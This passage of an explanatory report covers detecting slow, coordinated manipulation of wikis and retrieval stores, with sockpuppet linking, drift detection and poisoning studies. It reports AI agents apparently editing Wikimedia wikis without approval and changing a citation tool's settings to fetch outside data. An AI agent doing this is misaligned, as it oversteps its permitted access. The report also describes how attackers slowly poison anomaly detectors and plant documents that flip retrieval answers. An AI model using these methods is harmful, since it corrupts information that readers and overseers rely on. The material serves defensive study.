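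The evidence linking accounts must be separate from the evidence that their edits are slanted. Suppose that 1,000 honest editors make four edits each, and each edit is equally likely to soften or harden a page. About 62 of the editors will make only softening edits. Pooling the work of any three of those 62 gives twelve softening edits in a row. That would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of happening if the three had been chosen without regard to the direction of their edits, but choosing them from this group guarantees it. If a shared device had linked the three accounts before anyone looked at the direction of their edits, the twelve edits would be evidence of slant.

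### Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations

Wikipedia's volunteers have linked accounts by hand, and mostly in public, since at least 2009. By October 2026 they had identified almost 28,000 deceptive operators, according to Mantzarlis. Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations page, as it stood in May 2024, and Solorio, Hasan and Mizan (2013), in *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia*, describe the procedure:

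1. **Filing.** Any editor can open a case, but must immediately point to specific edits that suggest a connection. Typical evidence includes the articles and topics the accounts have in common, when they were opened, when they edit and how they vote in disputes.
2. **Behaviour.** An administrator, or a clerk who helps to run the cases, compares the accounts and judges whether one person probably controls them.
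3. **Technical data.** On request, a checkuser can examine the accounts' technical data, but only if the filer has also supplied clear behavioural evidence. Checkusers almost never link an account to an address in public.
4. **Decision.** If the evidence is good enough, an administrator blocks the sockpuppets indefinitely and decides what to do about the main account.

Obvious and disruptive sockpuppets need no technical check, according to Wikipedia's *Guide to filing cases*. A filer who suspects an administrator goes to the Arbitration Committee, which handles Wikipedia's most serious disputes.

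The rule that behavioural evidence must come first protects privacy and also makes a match more reliable. The Signpost (2021) reported a debate in which editors argued that checkuser data is no help without prior evidence of sockpuppetry. In a hypothetical example with 10,000 accounts, there are about 50 million pairs. If one unrelated pair in 1,000 shares an address, perhaps because both people use the same university network, checking every account would produce about 50,000 false matches. But if behaviour already suggests a 50% chance that two particular accounts belong to one person, and the check matches 90% of true pairs, a match raises that probability to 99.9%.

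This procedure works poorly against slow campaigns. Technical data go out of date, and Blablubbs's *How to file a good SPI* advises anyone reporting an account that has been quiet for years to build a case that doesn't depend on such data. Investigations also take time. In mid-May 2024, about 30 cases were waiting for a technical check, the oldest from early February.

Most importantly, nothing happens until an editor becomes suspicious. Wikimedia has been working on this since at least August 2025, when a project to show checkusers "suspicious accounts" appeared on Wikimedia Phabricator. Staff soon renamed these "suggested investigations".

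### Writing style and timing

Early programs for linking accounts compared how people write. Solorio and colleagues collected 623 cases, of which Wikipedia had confirmed 305 as sockpuppetry. Their program compared two editors' comments on discussion pages to judge whether one person had written both. In one confirmed case, both accounts left out the space after a full stop. The program reached an F1 score of 0.73, a decent result for comments that averaged 529 characters. But about half the pairs were true sockpuppets, a much higher share than in a real list of accounts. The researchers also dropped about 80 cases because the editors had never written on a discussion page, and a patient manipulator may never need to write on one.

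Other programs use the number and timing of an account's edits. Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, cite a 2014 study by Tsikerdekis and Zeadally, who found that both measures depart from the normal pattern over the months when an account is deceptive. A program can calculate such features for each account alone, without comparing 50 million pairs. However, they can only show that an account is unusual, not which other accounts belong to its group.

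*Sockpuppet detection in Wikimedia projects*, a research page on Wikimedia's coordination site, warns that a model trained on known sockpuppets probably finds abusive accounts that also happen to be sockpuppets. Such a model would miss slow manipulators because they are polite. The project preferred a tool that lists the accounts most similar to a given one and leaves the judgement to a checkuser. ISD's *Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024), a study of clustering texts by meaning, likewise recommends tying automated analysis to existing human investigations.

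### Learning a new operator's habits

Earlier programs merged all past cases into one training set and learned what sockpuppets have in common. Raszewski and De Kock instead wanted a model that could pick up one operator's habits from a few examples. Their method, meta-learning, prepares a general model for this by practising on past investigations:

1. Copy the general model.
2. Train the copy for five steps on one past investigation, so that it gets better at telling that operator's edits from other people's.
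3. Move the general model a fifth of the way towards the trained copy.
4. Repeat with another investigation.

The third step is θ ← θ + 0.2(θ′ − θ), where θ is the general model's parameters and θ′ is the copy's. Over thousands of repetitions, θ settles at values from which a little training is enough for most operators.

The researchers gathered more than 23,000 investigations from the English Wikipedia. For each edit, the model received only the page title and the edit summary, which is the editor's short description of the change (45 characters on average). The comparison edits came from other people who had worked on the same pages in the same period. The researchers used 1,355 of the 13,549 investigations with enough data for testing. In each test, the model trained on the operator's most active account and then had to pick out edits by the operator's other accounts. This is close to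 a real investigation, which often starts from one suspect.

In the table, the ranking score (AUROC) is the chance that the model rates a sockpuppet's edit above someone else's. Precision is the share of flagged edits that came from sockpuppets, and recall is the share of sockpuppet edits that the model flagged.

| Method | Ranking score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 34% | 50% |
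| One model trained on all past cases, then adapted | 63% | 51% | 75% |
| A new model for each case | 68% | 60% | 70% |
| Meta-learning | 79% | 69% | 71% |

Almost all of the gain over a new model for each case is in precision, which matters most here because a false alarm means a false accusation. But sockpuppets made 34% of the edits in the test. If they made 1%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 4%. These scores are for single edits. Averaging over all of an account's edits could work much better, but the researchers did not try it.

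Blank or uninformative edit summaries were a bigger problem than a small number of edits. Cases with fewer than 20 sockpuppet edits scored 79%, as good as cases with more than 50. Of all edits, 24% had no summary. In one case where the sockpuppets usually left the summary blank, the ranking score was 54%, hardly better than guessing. In another, where the summaries mostly just named the section, it was 61%. Raszewski and De Kock suggest giving the model the changed text as well.

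They also left out every operator whose main account had fewer than ten edits, so the campaign would not have qualified if three accounts had made four heater edits each. A summary such as "Figure not in cited source" would also have been weak evidence for the model, because honest editors write the same thing.

### Shared pages and sources

An operator who writes no comments still has to choose pages and sources. An organisation can use these choices, and the timing of edits, to draw a graph. Each account is a point, and a line joins two accounts that edited the same page, cited the same source or repeatedly worked within minutes of each other. The line is heavier when the accounts have more in common. A cluster of accounts joined by many heavy lines is a candidate for review.

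It is difficult to decide how much overlap between two accounts' edits is too much. Suppose two accounts have each edited 40 pages in a corpus of 100,000. If both chose their pages at random, the expected number of shared pages would be 40 × 40 / 100,000, or 0.016, and the chance of five or more would be about 5 in a trillion. An investigator who found five shared pages would naturally conclude that one person ran both accounts.

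But editors don't choose pages at random. Some pages attract far more editors than others, and people with the same hobby or job edit the same pages. The table shows the same calculation for two unconnected accounts under more realistic assumptions.

| How each account chooses its 40 pages | Expected shared pages | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 pages equally likely | 0.016 | 5 in a trillion |
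| 20 from the 1,000 most popular pages, 20 from the rest | 0.40 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 30 from 200 pages on home heating, 10 from the rest | 4.5 | Nearly 1 in 2 |

Popularity alone makes the coincidence millions of times more likely. If 10,000 accounts all chose pages as in the second row, about 1,300 innocent pairs would share five or more. When two accounts have a common interest, an investigator should expect them to share five pages.

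A simple correction is to give more weight to pages that few accounts have edited. The program can score each shared page by dividing the total number of accounts by the number that edited the page, then taking the natural logarithm. With 10,000 accounts, a page that 2,000 of them have edited scores 1.6, and a page with three editors scores 8.1.

A better correction compares the real graph with shuffled versions of it. The program picks two edits at random, say account A's edit to page 1 and account B's edit to page 2, and swaps the pages. After many thousands of swaps, each account has as many pages as before and each page as many editors, but any coordination has disappeared. The program then counts how many pages A and B share, and repeats the shuffle and count perhaps 1,000 times. It can allow for common interests by swapping only pages on the same topic, and for the news by swapping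 only edits from the same week.

If A and B share five pages in the real graph but never more than two in 1,000 shuffles, the overlap is good evidence against a pair already under suspicion, but poor evidence if the program found them by searching all 50 million pairs, since about 50,000 would pass a 1 in 1,000 test by chance. Shuffling also fails on small topics. If the same three accounts make nearly all the edits to a dozen heater pages, every shuffle will contain about as much overlap as the real graph. Network researchers have long used this kind of shuffle, but how well it works against slow manipulation is an open question.

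When two accounts share pages, sources and timing, these similarities often have a single cause. On the day of a recall, thirty honest editors may change the same page within an hour and cite the same news agency. An investigator who multiplies the probabilities as if the three similarities were independent will greatly overstate the evidence. Grouping accounts can cause a related error. If A resembles B and B resembles C, a program that links accounts through chains of resemblance will put A and C together even if they have nothing in common, so one false link can merge two innocent groups.

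A manipulator can avoid page overlap by giving each account its own pages, but the accounts may still cite the same obscure magazine or make edits that benefit the same company. Accounts run by a contractor with several clients, like the one Portland allegedly hired, may be easier to link than those run by someone with a single cause, because few honest editors care about the reputations of both Qatar and an agricultural charity.

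### Inside an organisation and across websites

A company usually knows who its staff are, so it can use the same method on more traits, though all of these also have innocent explanations.

| Shared trait | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Login or access key | A team uses one account for all its imports |
| Upload tool | Everyone has the same software, so only an unusual version or setting is informative |
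| Publisher of the cited sources | A large publisher owns many magazines |
| Server address of the cited websites | Hosting firms put many unrelated sites on one server |
| Long passages of text | Press releases, news agency reports and standard legal wording |

An access key is often the most revealing trait, because a manipulator inside the company may upload documents under several names through one automatic import. The key is useful only if the log records it with each change.

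A program can find websites that repeat one text by cutting each page into overlapping runs of eight words and counting the runs that two pages share. A page of 307 words has 300 such runs. If two pages of that length share 240 runs, they contain 360 different runs between them, so the overlap is 240 / 360, or 67%. Paraphrasing destroys these matches, but shared mistakes survive it better. If two buyer's guides give the same wrong year for a heater's recall, probably either one copied the other or both copied a third.

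The company can group web pages by their common origin without finding out who owns the websites. Suppose five buyer's guides repeat a paragraph from the maker's press release, which presents the Veskar 40 as safe with a window open. A reviewer or a retrieval system could easily mistake these for five independent confirmations, but the company can count them as one source, the maker. This would also reduce the influence of a network of sites like the one the Social Design Agency planned, and a wrong grouping harms nobody.

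### Language models and AI agents

People could disguise their writing style before language models existed. Solorio and colleagues describe an experiment in which volunteers deliberately changed how they wrote, and the best methods of the time did worse at identifying them. With a language model, the disguise takes almost no effort, since the model can rewrite each account's comments in a different voice. Raszewski and De Kock say sockpuppet operators are likely to do this next, but they did not test their method against it.

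The same tools can also make unrelated accounts look linked. If thousands of honest editors ask the same chatbot to polish their edit summaries, the summaries will resemble one another. Investigators should therefore treat a match in style as weak evidence that accounts are linked, and a difference in style as almost no evidence that they are separate.

AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with little supervision, have also begun to edit wikis. On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation published an investigation of agents that it believes OpenAI operated. In a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the foundation said that none of the edits were to pages that general readers see and that nearly all were tests in sandboxes, which are pages set aside for practice. A small number changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently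 to let the agents fetch data from other sites through it. Wikipedia allows bots that disclose themselves and get the community's approval, but nobody had asked for approval for these agents. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment.

The foundation warned that agents might make misleading edits on a large scale, but it did not report finding any. It also found no evidence that agents had used its systems to coordinate, although some had left notes about their tasks in a note-taking tool it hosts.

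The episode is more informative about attribution. The foundation began its search only after reading reports about agents on other sites. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the foundation's chief product and technology officer, Selena Deckelmann, expressing concern about "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity".

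Agents also weaken the technical evidence. If many customers of one AI company send agents to a wiki from that company's servers, their accounts may share network addresses and writing style even if they are otherwise unrelated. A manipulator's agents could hide among them. A wiki could require agents to identify their operators, which would help with operators who answer honestly.

### False accusations and privacy

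Accusations of sockpuppetry are often wrong, even when an experienced editor makes them. In Solorio and colleagues' collection of 410 investigations, administrators rejected 105, about a quarter. The collection is not a random sample, so the true rate may differ. A program that searches all pairs of accounts, not just those already under suspicion, would be wrong much more often.

Wikipedia's guide to filing cases rules out technical checks that editors request on themselves to prove their innocence. The rule makes sense, because someone with two accounts could use two devices, but it leaves an innocent editor with little defence except their own explanation. An investigator should therefore ask for that explanation before blocking anyone.

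Some people need a second account because their edits could expose them to political or religious persecution. Raszewski and De Kock warn that their method could reveal the connection between such a person's accounts, because it does not distinguish harmful groups from harmless ones. Publishing a list of suspected links could endanger someone even if every link is correct.

Wikipedia has been restricting access to the network addresses of people who edit without logging in. *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends* (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025) reports that their edits on the English Wikipedia now appear under names such as "~2025-01234-78" instead. Only administrators and holders of a special right can see the addresses (The Signpost, 2025). *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses* (Sifaoui, 2025) explains that they may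 use the addresses only against vandalism, harassment, spam and other breaches of policy.

This protects contributors but makes outside investigations harder. In 2007 Virgil Griffith built a public database that matched anonymous edits to the companies whose networks they came from, though most of the edits it found were minor or harmless. Stanford's *How to Investigate Wikipedia* still listed some network addresses among the public records. For new edits, journalists must now rely on editing behaviour or on someone with access to the addresses.

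An organisation can reduce the harm from false links by requiring stronger evidence for more serious actions. A weak link is enough to pool two accounts' screening scores or to show their edits to the same reviewer, because neither step affects the editors if the link is wrong. Blocking an account or confronting an employee requires a strong link and a separate judgement about whether the edits did harm. The organisation should also log every search of private data and have someone outside the investigating team review the log.

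## Measuring how a topic drifts over many changes

A manipulator who uses a new account and device for every page leaves almost nothing that links the changes to each other, but the campaign still has to change the text to have any effect. An organisation can therefore measure a topic at regular intervals, regardless of who wrote it. A topic here means all the pages or passages on one subject, such as everything a document store holds on the Veskar 40.

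### What to measure

The table applies four measures to the heater page.

| Measure | January to December | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | Of ten claims, two stay, three change and five disappear; one new claim comes in | Deletions and reversals | Criticism that someone moves down the page |
| Stance towards the maker, from −1 to 1 | From −0.70 to −0.33 | Softer wording and one-sided selection of facts | A false number in a neutral sentence |
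| Mix of cited sources | A trade magazine and the maker's manual replace the laboratory report | Loss of independent sources | Slanted wording with the same source |
| Average embedding | Probably a small change, since every version is about a gas heater | New subject matter and large rewrites | Negations and changed numbers |

A language model counts claims by splitting each snapshot into single statements and matching them with those in an earlier snapshot. This finds the deletions that most screening programs ignore. All five claims that disappeared from the heater page were unfavourable to the maker, but this is weak evidence of manipulation. Eight of the ten claims in January were unfavourable, so deleting five at random would remove only unfavourable ones 22% of the time. If the same thing happened on five such pages, the probability of it happening by chance would be about 1 in 1,800.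 The matching also has to recognise paraphrases, because a program that treats a paraphrase as one lost claim and one new claim will report drift after every honest copy-edit.

For stance, the model rates each claim as unfavourable (−1), neutral (0) or favourable (1) to a named subject, and the program averages the ratings. The choice of subject matters, because a left-right political scale could have missed the slant in 4hgoat's edits to Amish Shah's page. The organisation should also rate all snapshots with the same model version. If it switches versions, it has to rate the old snapshots again, because a difference between the two versions' ratings may look like drift.

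The mix of sources is easier to measure. Suppose a topic's citations change over a year as follows:

| Type of source | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Independent laboratories | 40% | 10% |
| News outlets | 30% | 25% |
| The maker | 20% | 40% |
| Trade magazines | 10% | 25% |

Half the sum of the differences is 35%, which is the share of citations that would have to change type to turn one mix into the other. This measure would probably have detected the removal of independent evaluations from AGRA's page. Dead links and new publications also affect it, so a change in the mix is a reason to examine the sources that were removed.

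A program can average the embeddings (the vectors a retriever uses) of all passages on a topic and measure the distance between the old average and the new one. This takes little compute, and nobody has to choose a subject in advance. But "safe indoors" and "unsafe indoors" often have similar embeddings, so an answer can reverse while the average hardly moves. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes a similar weakness in fraud detection. Fraudsters imitate legitimate customers, so incoming transactions still match the reference data even though the model no longer separates fraudulent transactions from legitimate ones.

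A partial remedy is to write pairs of sentences that differ only in slant, average the differences between their vectors, and measure how far the topic moves in that direction. Tracking claims and stance is probably worth the extra work for a product whose safety matters. The average embedding is more useful as a quick check on everything else.

### Standard drift detectors

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), one of the oldest of many existing detectors for data streams, tracks a classifier's error rate. It records the lowest rate so far and raises an alarm when the current rate is well above it. If the lowest rate was 10% over 1,000 items, its standard error is about 0.95 percentage points. DDM then raises an alarm when the current rate plus its own standard error exceeds 10% plus three times 0.95, or about 12.9%.

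Korycki and Krawczyk describe a variant, EDDM, that measures the distance between one mistake and the next. It reacts better to slow changes but worse to sudden ones. Both methods require knowing which of the classifier's answers were wrong. Pages on gas heaters don't come labeled with their correct stance, so people would have to label a steady supply of passages by hand.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) needs only a series of numbers, such as monthly stance scores. It keeps a window of recent measurements and compares the average of the older part with that of the newer part. If the averages differ by more than a threshold, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. The window grows as long as ADWIN detects no change, so it retains more evidence of slow drift than a window of fixed length would. After an alarm, however, the new state becomes the baseline for later comparisons.

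Two-sample tests compare whole sets of passages. A common one, maximum mean discrepancy, can detect changes that leave the average alone, such as when moderate passages give way to equal amounts of praise and criticism. Its square is

MMD² = A + B − 2C,

where A is the average similarity between passages in the old set, B the same for the new set, and C the average similarity between an old passage and a new one. If A is 0.60, B is 0.58 and C is 0.55, the result is 0.08. To find out whether this is more than chance, the program mixes the two sets, divides them at random perhaps 1,000 times and recalculates the value each time.

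That shuffle assumes the two sets are separate samples, but two snapshots of a wiki share most of their text. For snapshots, it is better to keep each page's two versions paired and randomly swap only their dates. Pages that did not change then have no effect on the comparison.

A drift detector can also fail because the model it monitors keeps learning. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) shows that a classifier that has already adapted to new data can make too few errors to trigger its detector. A fixed classifier avoids this problem, but its accuracy after a complete shift was up to about 24 percentage points lower. An organisation can use both, with a model that keeps learning to answer questions and a fixed one used only to measure drift.

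### Why a moving baseline absorbs slow change

Suppose a manipulator shifts a topic's stance by 0.1 standard deviations a month, and each monthly average has a standard error of 0.2. The difference between two monthly averages has a standard error of 0.2 × √2, or about 0.28. Dividing the shift by that error gives z, the number of standard errors the topic appears to have moved.

| Months since the start | z against the previous month | z against the month before the start |
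|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 0.35 | 4.2 |

The monthly comparison never gets stronger, because each month's distortion becomes part of the standard for the next. With an alarm threshold of z = 3, it has about a 5% chance of raising an alarm during the year, compared with 1.6% without manipulation. Comparing each month with a frozen baseline, a trusted past state that stays fixed, has an 89% chance of raising an alarm in the twelfth month alone. Using the average of twelve undisturbed months as the baseline, instead of a single month, raises the expected z in that month from 4.2 to 5.8, because one unusual month affects an average less.

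Renewing the baseline every year lets manipulators shift a topic a little each year. A drift of 0.05 a month produces a z of only 2.1 by the end of each year, so it would usually go unnoticed. After five years, the z against the original baseline would be 10.6. An organisation that renews its baseline should therefore keep the old ones and continue to compare against them.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) shows how much the length of a detector's memory matters. The detector averages past items and rejects any new item further than a radius, r, from that average. An attacker who knows the average places each new item exactly r from it, where the detector still accepts the item, and so pulls the average toward it.

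If the detector keeps a fixed number of items, n, then i attack items move the average by i/n radii. If it starts with n items and keeps every new one, i attack items move the average by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. The table shows how many items the attacker needs when n is 1,000 and no honest items arrive during the attack.

| Distance to move the average | Fixed memory | Unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
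| 1 radius | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| 3 radii | 3,000 | 19,000 |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | 147,000 |

Unlimited memory is safer because each new item has less influence on the average than the one before. But this applies to legitimate items too, so the detector also becomes slow to adjust to real changes. A frozen baseline is the extreme case, since no new item can move it.

Honest items limit the damage even when memory is short, because they pull the average back. If the attacker supplies a share ν of all items, the average settles at about ν/(1 − ν) radii from where it began, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies a tenth of the items can therefore move it about 0.11 radii. Kloft and Laskov calculated the share an attacker would need to hide each of 20 known attacks on web servers, and their results ranged from about 5% to 15%. For one attack the calculated share was 15.2%, and in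 a simulation that attack failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%.

This is reassuring for a busy website but much less so for a quiet page like the one about the heater, where the manipulator made all twelve of the year's edits. Honest edits also do not automatically reverse the drift, because an editor who corrects the recall date does not restore the missing laboratory figure. The protection works best for large topics with many active editors.

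### Experiments with gradual poisoning

Researchers have tested slow poisoning mainly on detectors for computer networks and machines. An early test used a detector that learned the normal traffic of Abilene, an American research network, and flagged traffic that did not fit. Without poisoning, it missed 4% of attacks that flood a network with traffic. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, added junk traffic in the week before the attack so that the detector would learn it as normal. A 10% increase in traffic on the affected links raised the share of missed attacks to 24%. When they increased the traffic by 5% a week over three weeks, the attack had a 50% chance of going undetected. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, developed a defence for this type of detector.

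Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about a detector for a water treatment plant. They assumed an attacker who knew everything about the detector and could falsify a sensor's readings. The detector retrained regularly, but only on readings that had not raised an alarm. Kravchik and Shabtai could hide only four of ten recorded attacks, and only after making them much smaller. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of these four, and lowering the alarm threshold stopped the other. The researchers attributed this resistance to the strong internal structure of physical data. For example, when a tank is filling, the flow and level readings must be consistent.

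A follow-up largely reversed this result. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) hid most of the attacks they tried on data from the same plant. Two of these attacks had been impossible to hide in 2020 when the detector modelled four sensors, but now took only one or two poisoned sequences to hide with the same four. The researchers had found that their earlier method of constructing the poison from recorded attacks was imprecise, so the first result partly reflected weak poisoning.

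The follow-up found that, on artificial signals, an attacker with unlimited time could make the detector accept almost anything, but often needed more poisoned data than the detector had originally trained on. Running two detectors together, one with a short view of the data and one with a longer view, also made the attack harder. In one test, the attacker needed 8 poisoned sequences against the short-view detector alone, 5 against the longer-view detector alone, and 62 against both together. This supports monitoring a topic over several periods, although nobody has shown that the gain would be as large for text.

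Korycki and Krawczyk tested five existing drift detectors on 12 data streams with false labels or small invented patterns. When 5% or 10% of the labels were false, the classifiers that relied on these detectors still worked acceptably, but at higher rates many approached random guessing. A detector they designed to resist poisoning held up even when 25% of the labels were false. However, they placed the false labels at random points in the stream, so the experiment tests resistance to contamination more than detection of a slow push in one direction.

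In the most direct study of slow drift, *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) gave four simulated robots a model that predicts their next sensor readings, then gradually falsified those readings. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, and the first 300 served as a fixed baseline. Hong tried 16 intensities of drift and two shapes, a steady increase and a wave that rose and fell every 100 steps. He used three types of detector to look for unusually large or variable prediction errors.

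The detection rate rose sharply from almost 0% to almost 100% once the intensity of steady drift passed a threshold. That threshold varied about tenfold between detector settings for one robot, and a formula fitted to all four robots predicted it poorly. An organisation would therefore have to find the threshold for each kind of corpus by experiment. For one of the robots, detectors also raised false alarms in 12% to 44% of runs with almost no drift. A frozen baseline is of little use if the normal data are that erratic.

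No detector found the wave at any intensity. Hong attributes this to positive and negative deviations cancelling out over each cycle. This seems incomplete, because the detectors used squared errors, which do not cancel. The wave's small size may be part of the reason. At the highest intensity, it never exceeded 0.5, while a steady drift of only 0.004 per step reaches 2.8 by the end of a run. The equivalent on a wiki would be someone slanting a page for a week and then restoring it. A monthly average would hardly change, but the log would contain both edits.

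A baseline that learns from manipulated data will follow the manipulation whether the data are sensor readings or stance scores, so these experiments apply in principle to text. Their numerical results don't, because the Abilene detector received 2,016 measurements a week, while the heater page had one edit a month. Text also has no physical laws to keep its parts consistent, so an editor can remove a measured figure without affecting anything else on the page.

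The attacker's goal is different too. In the network and water plant experiments, slow poisoning prepares for a later attack that the defender may still stop, whereas in a knowledge corpus the slow change is itself the harm. A text detector therefore has to catch the slow change, the stage that the attackers in these experiments designed to go unnoticed. In most of the experiments, however, attackers are assumed to know the detector in detail, which few wiki editors would. A separate detector may also be harder to fool than the model it protects. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) describes attacks that worked on a malware classifier but not very well on its drift detector.

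Nobody appears to have published a test of a drift detection system on a slow manipulation campaign in text. The closest experiments with text add or alter documents all at once. Claims about how well drift detection works on wikis and document stores, including the calculations here, are therefore predictions.

### Separating manipulation from honest change

Comparing the topic with a frozen baseline detects any lasting change, and most lasting changes are honest. Suppose honest edits also move the topic at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2 each month, and these movements persist. After twelve months, their total has a standard deviation of about 0.69, which lowers the z-score of the manipulator's 1.2 shift from 4.2 to 1.6.

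Experiments on other data suggest that the increase in false alarms can be smaller. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) studied a detector for networks of linked items and simulated honest drift with the alarm threshold frozen. False alarms rose from 5% to 6.1% on one dataset and 7.1% on another. When each item also drifted independently of its neighbours, the rate reached 13.2% in the worst case. But the researchers chose how much drift to simulate, and a product recall could change a topic far more.

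An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of an attack. *Online AutoML* (2026) makes the same point about data from internet-connected devices. EDDM sometimes raised an alarm when poisoning occurred, but those were only a small share of its alarms.

The best way to remove honest change from the measurement is to compare the topic with others that should have changed in the same way. For the heater page, these controls could be eight pages about other portable gas heaters, similar in age, popularity and editing activity. If a new safety standard makes the heater page more favourable, it will do the same to the controls.

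Suppose the Veskar 40's stance has risen by 1.2 and that of the controls by 0.3 on average, an excess of 0.9. The standard error is about 0.28 for the heater and 0.1 for the average of the eight controls, which gives 0.3 for the difference and a z of 3. This calculation ignores lasting honest changes that affect only one page, so the real z would be lower. The organisation should choose the controls before it looks at the results, because someone who tries enough combinations of controls can make almost any topic look suspicious or innocent.

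Controls fail if the same campaign affects them. If a trade association softens the pages of all nine heaters, they move together and the excess is zero. Adding some controls from outside the industry, such as electric heaters, helps, although they will share fewer of the honest changes. Controls also cannot account for news about a single product. If the maker of the Veskar 40 really replaced the burner, the heater's page should improve while the others stay the same.

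That requires a reference outside the corpus. The organisation can list the outside facts on which the main claims depend and check whether they have changed too:

- The laboratory's report still gives 180 parts per million.
- The regulator's database contains no newer test.
- The accident register still lists 14 poisonings.

If all three are true, the page has become milder without any news to explain it. But the reference must be independent of the corpus, because a buyer's guide that copies the page will drift with it.

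Other language editions can serve as both controls and references, as they did for the Croatian page on Jasenovac. A program could translate the pages, extract their claims and list the ones that only one edition leaves out or contradicts. Editions may differ for legitimate reasons, such as which sources their editors can read. Several editions may also repeat the same false or slanted claim, since editors often translate pages from one edition to another.

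The Croatian case also shows a weakness of every frozen baseline, since the past state may not have been sound. By 2017, the same group had controlled the edition for at least six years, so a baseline from that year would have made the group's distortions look normal. A program that measured only change might even have raised an alarm in 2021 if editors had corrected the page. Someone therefore needs to check the baseline text against outside sources before freezing it, at least for topics where an error could hurt people.

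### Watching thousands of topics

A z of 3 looks like strong evidence for one topic, since chance alone produces it in about 1 of 740 tests. But an organisation that measures 5,000 topics would get about seven such results every month by chance. If it uses four measures, it runs 240,000 tests a year and can expect about 320 false alarms. Some of these will repeat. For example, if the baseline month happened to be unusually critical of a product, every later month will look too favourable.

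The simplest correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 5,000 topics at 5%, the chance for each topic must be no more than 1 in 100,000, which requires a z of 4.3. The manipulated topic in the first calculation has an expected z of 4.2 after a year, so it would have only about an even chance of reaching that threshold.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the share of alarms that are false, not the chance of any false alarm. The program calculates a p-value for each topic, which is the probability that noise alone would produce a shift at least as large. It then sorts the topics by p-value, smallest first, and compares each p-value with a limit. With 5,000 topics and a tolerated share of 10%, the limit is the topic's rank multiplied by 0.00002 (0.1/5,000).

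| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.00002 |
| 2 | 0.000008 | 0.00004 |
| 3 | 0.00003 | 0.00006 |
| 4 | 0.00007 | 0.00008 |
| 5 | 0.00009 | 0.00010 |
| 6 | 0.0004 | 0.00012 |

If no later topic falls below its limit, the program raises an alarm for the first five. On average, no more than a tenth of such alarms should come from noise, provided the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. But the procedure counts an alarm as correct whenever the topic really changed. If honest updates changed 50 topics that year and manipulation changed one, nearly all the alarms counted as correct will come from honest updates.

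An organisation with thousands of topics can also use the topics themselves to learn how much honest change is normal. It calculates how far each one has moved from its baseline, sorts them by that distance and investigates as many as it has time for. This does not require any assumption about the noise, but it may not help much. If lasting honest changes are the size assumed above, the manipulated topic has a z of 1.6 and would typically rank about 270th out of 5,000, so a team that checks the top 20 would miss it.

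If good controls removed enough shared change to halve the lasting honest movement, the same topic would have a z of about 2.7 and rank roughly 18th. The organisation could also rank the topics that affect safety separately. Among 200 such topics, the manipulated one would rank about 11th even without controls.

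## Testing a retrieval system's answers after each update

Drift measures rank topics by how much their text has changed, but a small change can reverse an answer. An organisation can look for such reversals directly by asking its retrieval system the same questions before and after each update.

### Why averages stay still while an answer flips

An average counts every passage in the store equally, while the model receives only the few that the retriever ranks highest. If the retriever passes on five passages from a store of 100,000, rewriting one of those five changes a fifth of the model's evidence but only one of the 100,000 passages in the average. Answers also change abruptly, even when the text changes gradually. The heater page's stance softens over many edits, but the answer to "Is it safe indoors?" stays "no" until one of them changes it to "yes".

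The best-known demonstration, *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), used planted documents rather than slow edits. It planted five texts per targeted question in three stores of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. With one of the models tested, the system then gave the planted answer to 91% to 99% of the targeted questions, depending on the store. The planted texts changed at most 0.4% of the answers to 1,000 other questions, so an organisation tracking average accuracy on a random sample would not have noticed the attack.

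Simple defences did little to stop the attack. Rewording each question before the search lowered the success rate from 97% to 87% on one dataset, and deleting exact duplicates had no effect. When the system retrieved 50 texts instead of five, the attack still succeeded on more than 40% of questions in another dataset.

*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5-mini, on 921 questions, each with and without a single planted document. The table shows how often the system switched to the planted answer on questions it had answered correctly without the document.

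| Design of the system | Document written to persuade the model | Ordinary passage with a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval of ten passages | 82% | 31% |
| Model runs its own searches | 44% | 9% |
| Model writes code to go through about 2,600 passages | 24% | 16% |

Korn acknowledges that the third design may be resistant partly because it processes so much honest text. The passages in the right-hand column are closer to slow manipulation because they resemble ordinary errors. But Korn used only questions for which the system had already found a passage with the correct answer, and he left that passage in place. A manipulator who rewrites the correct passage has less correct text to compete with, so the rates for slow campaigns may be higher than these.

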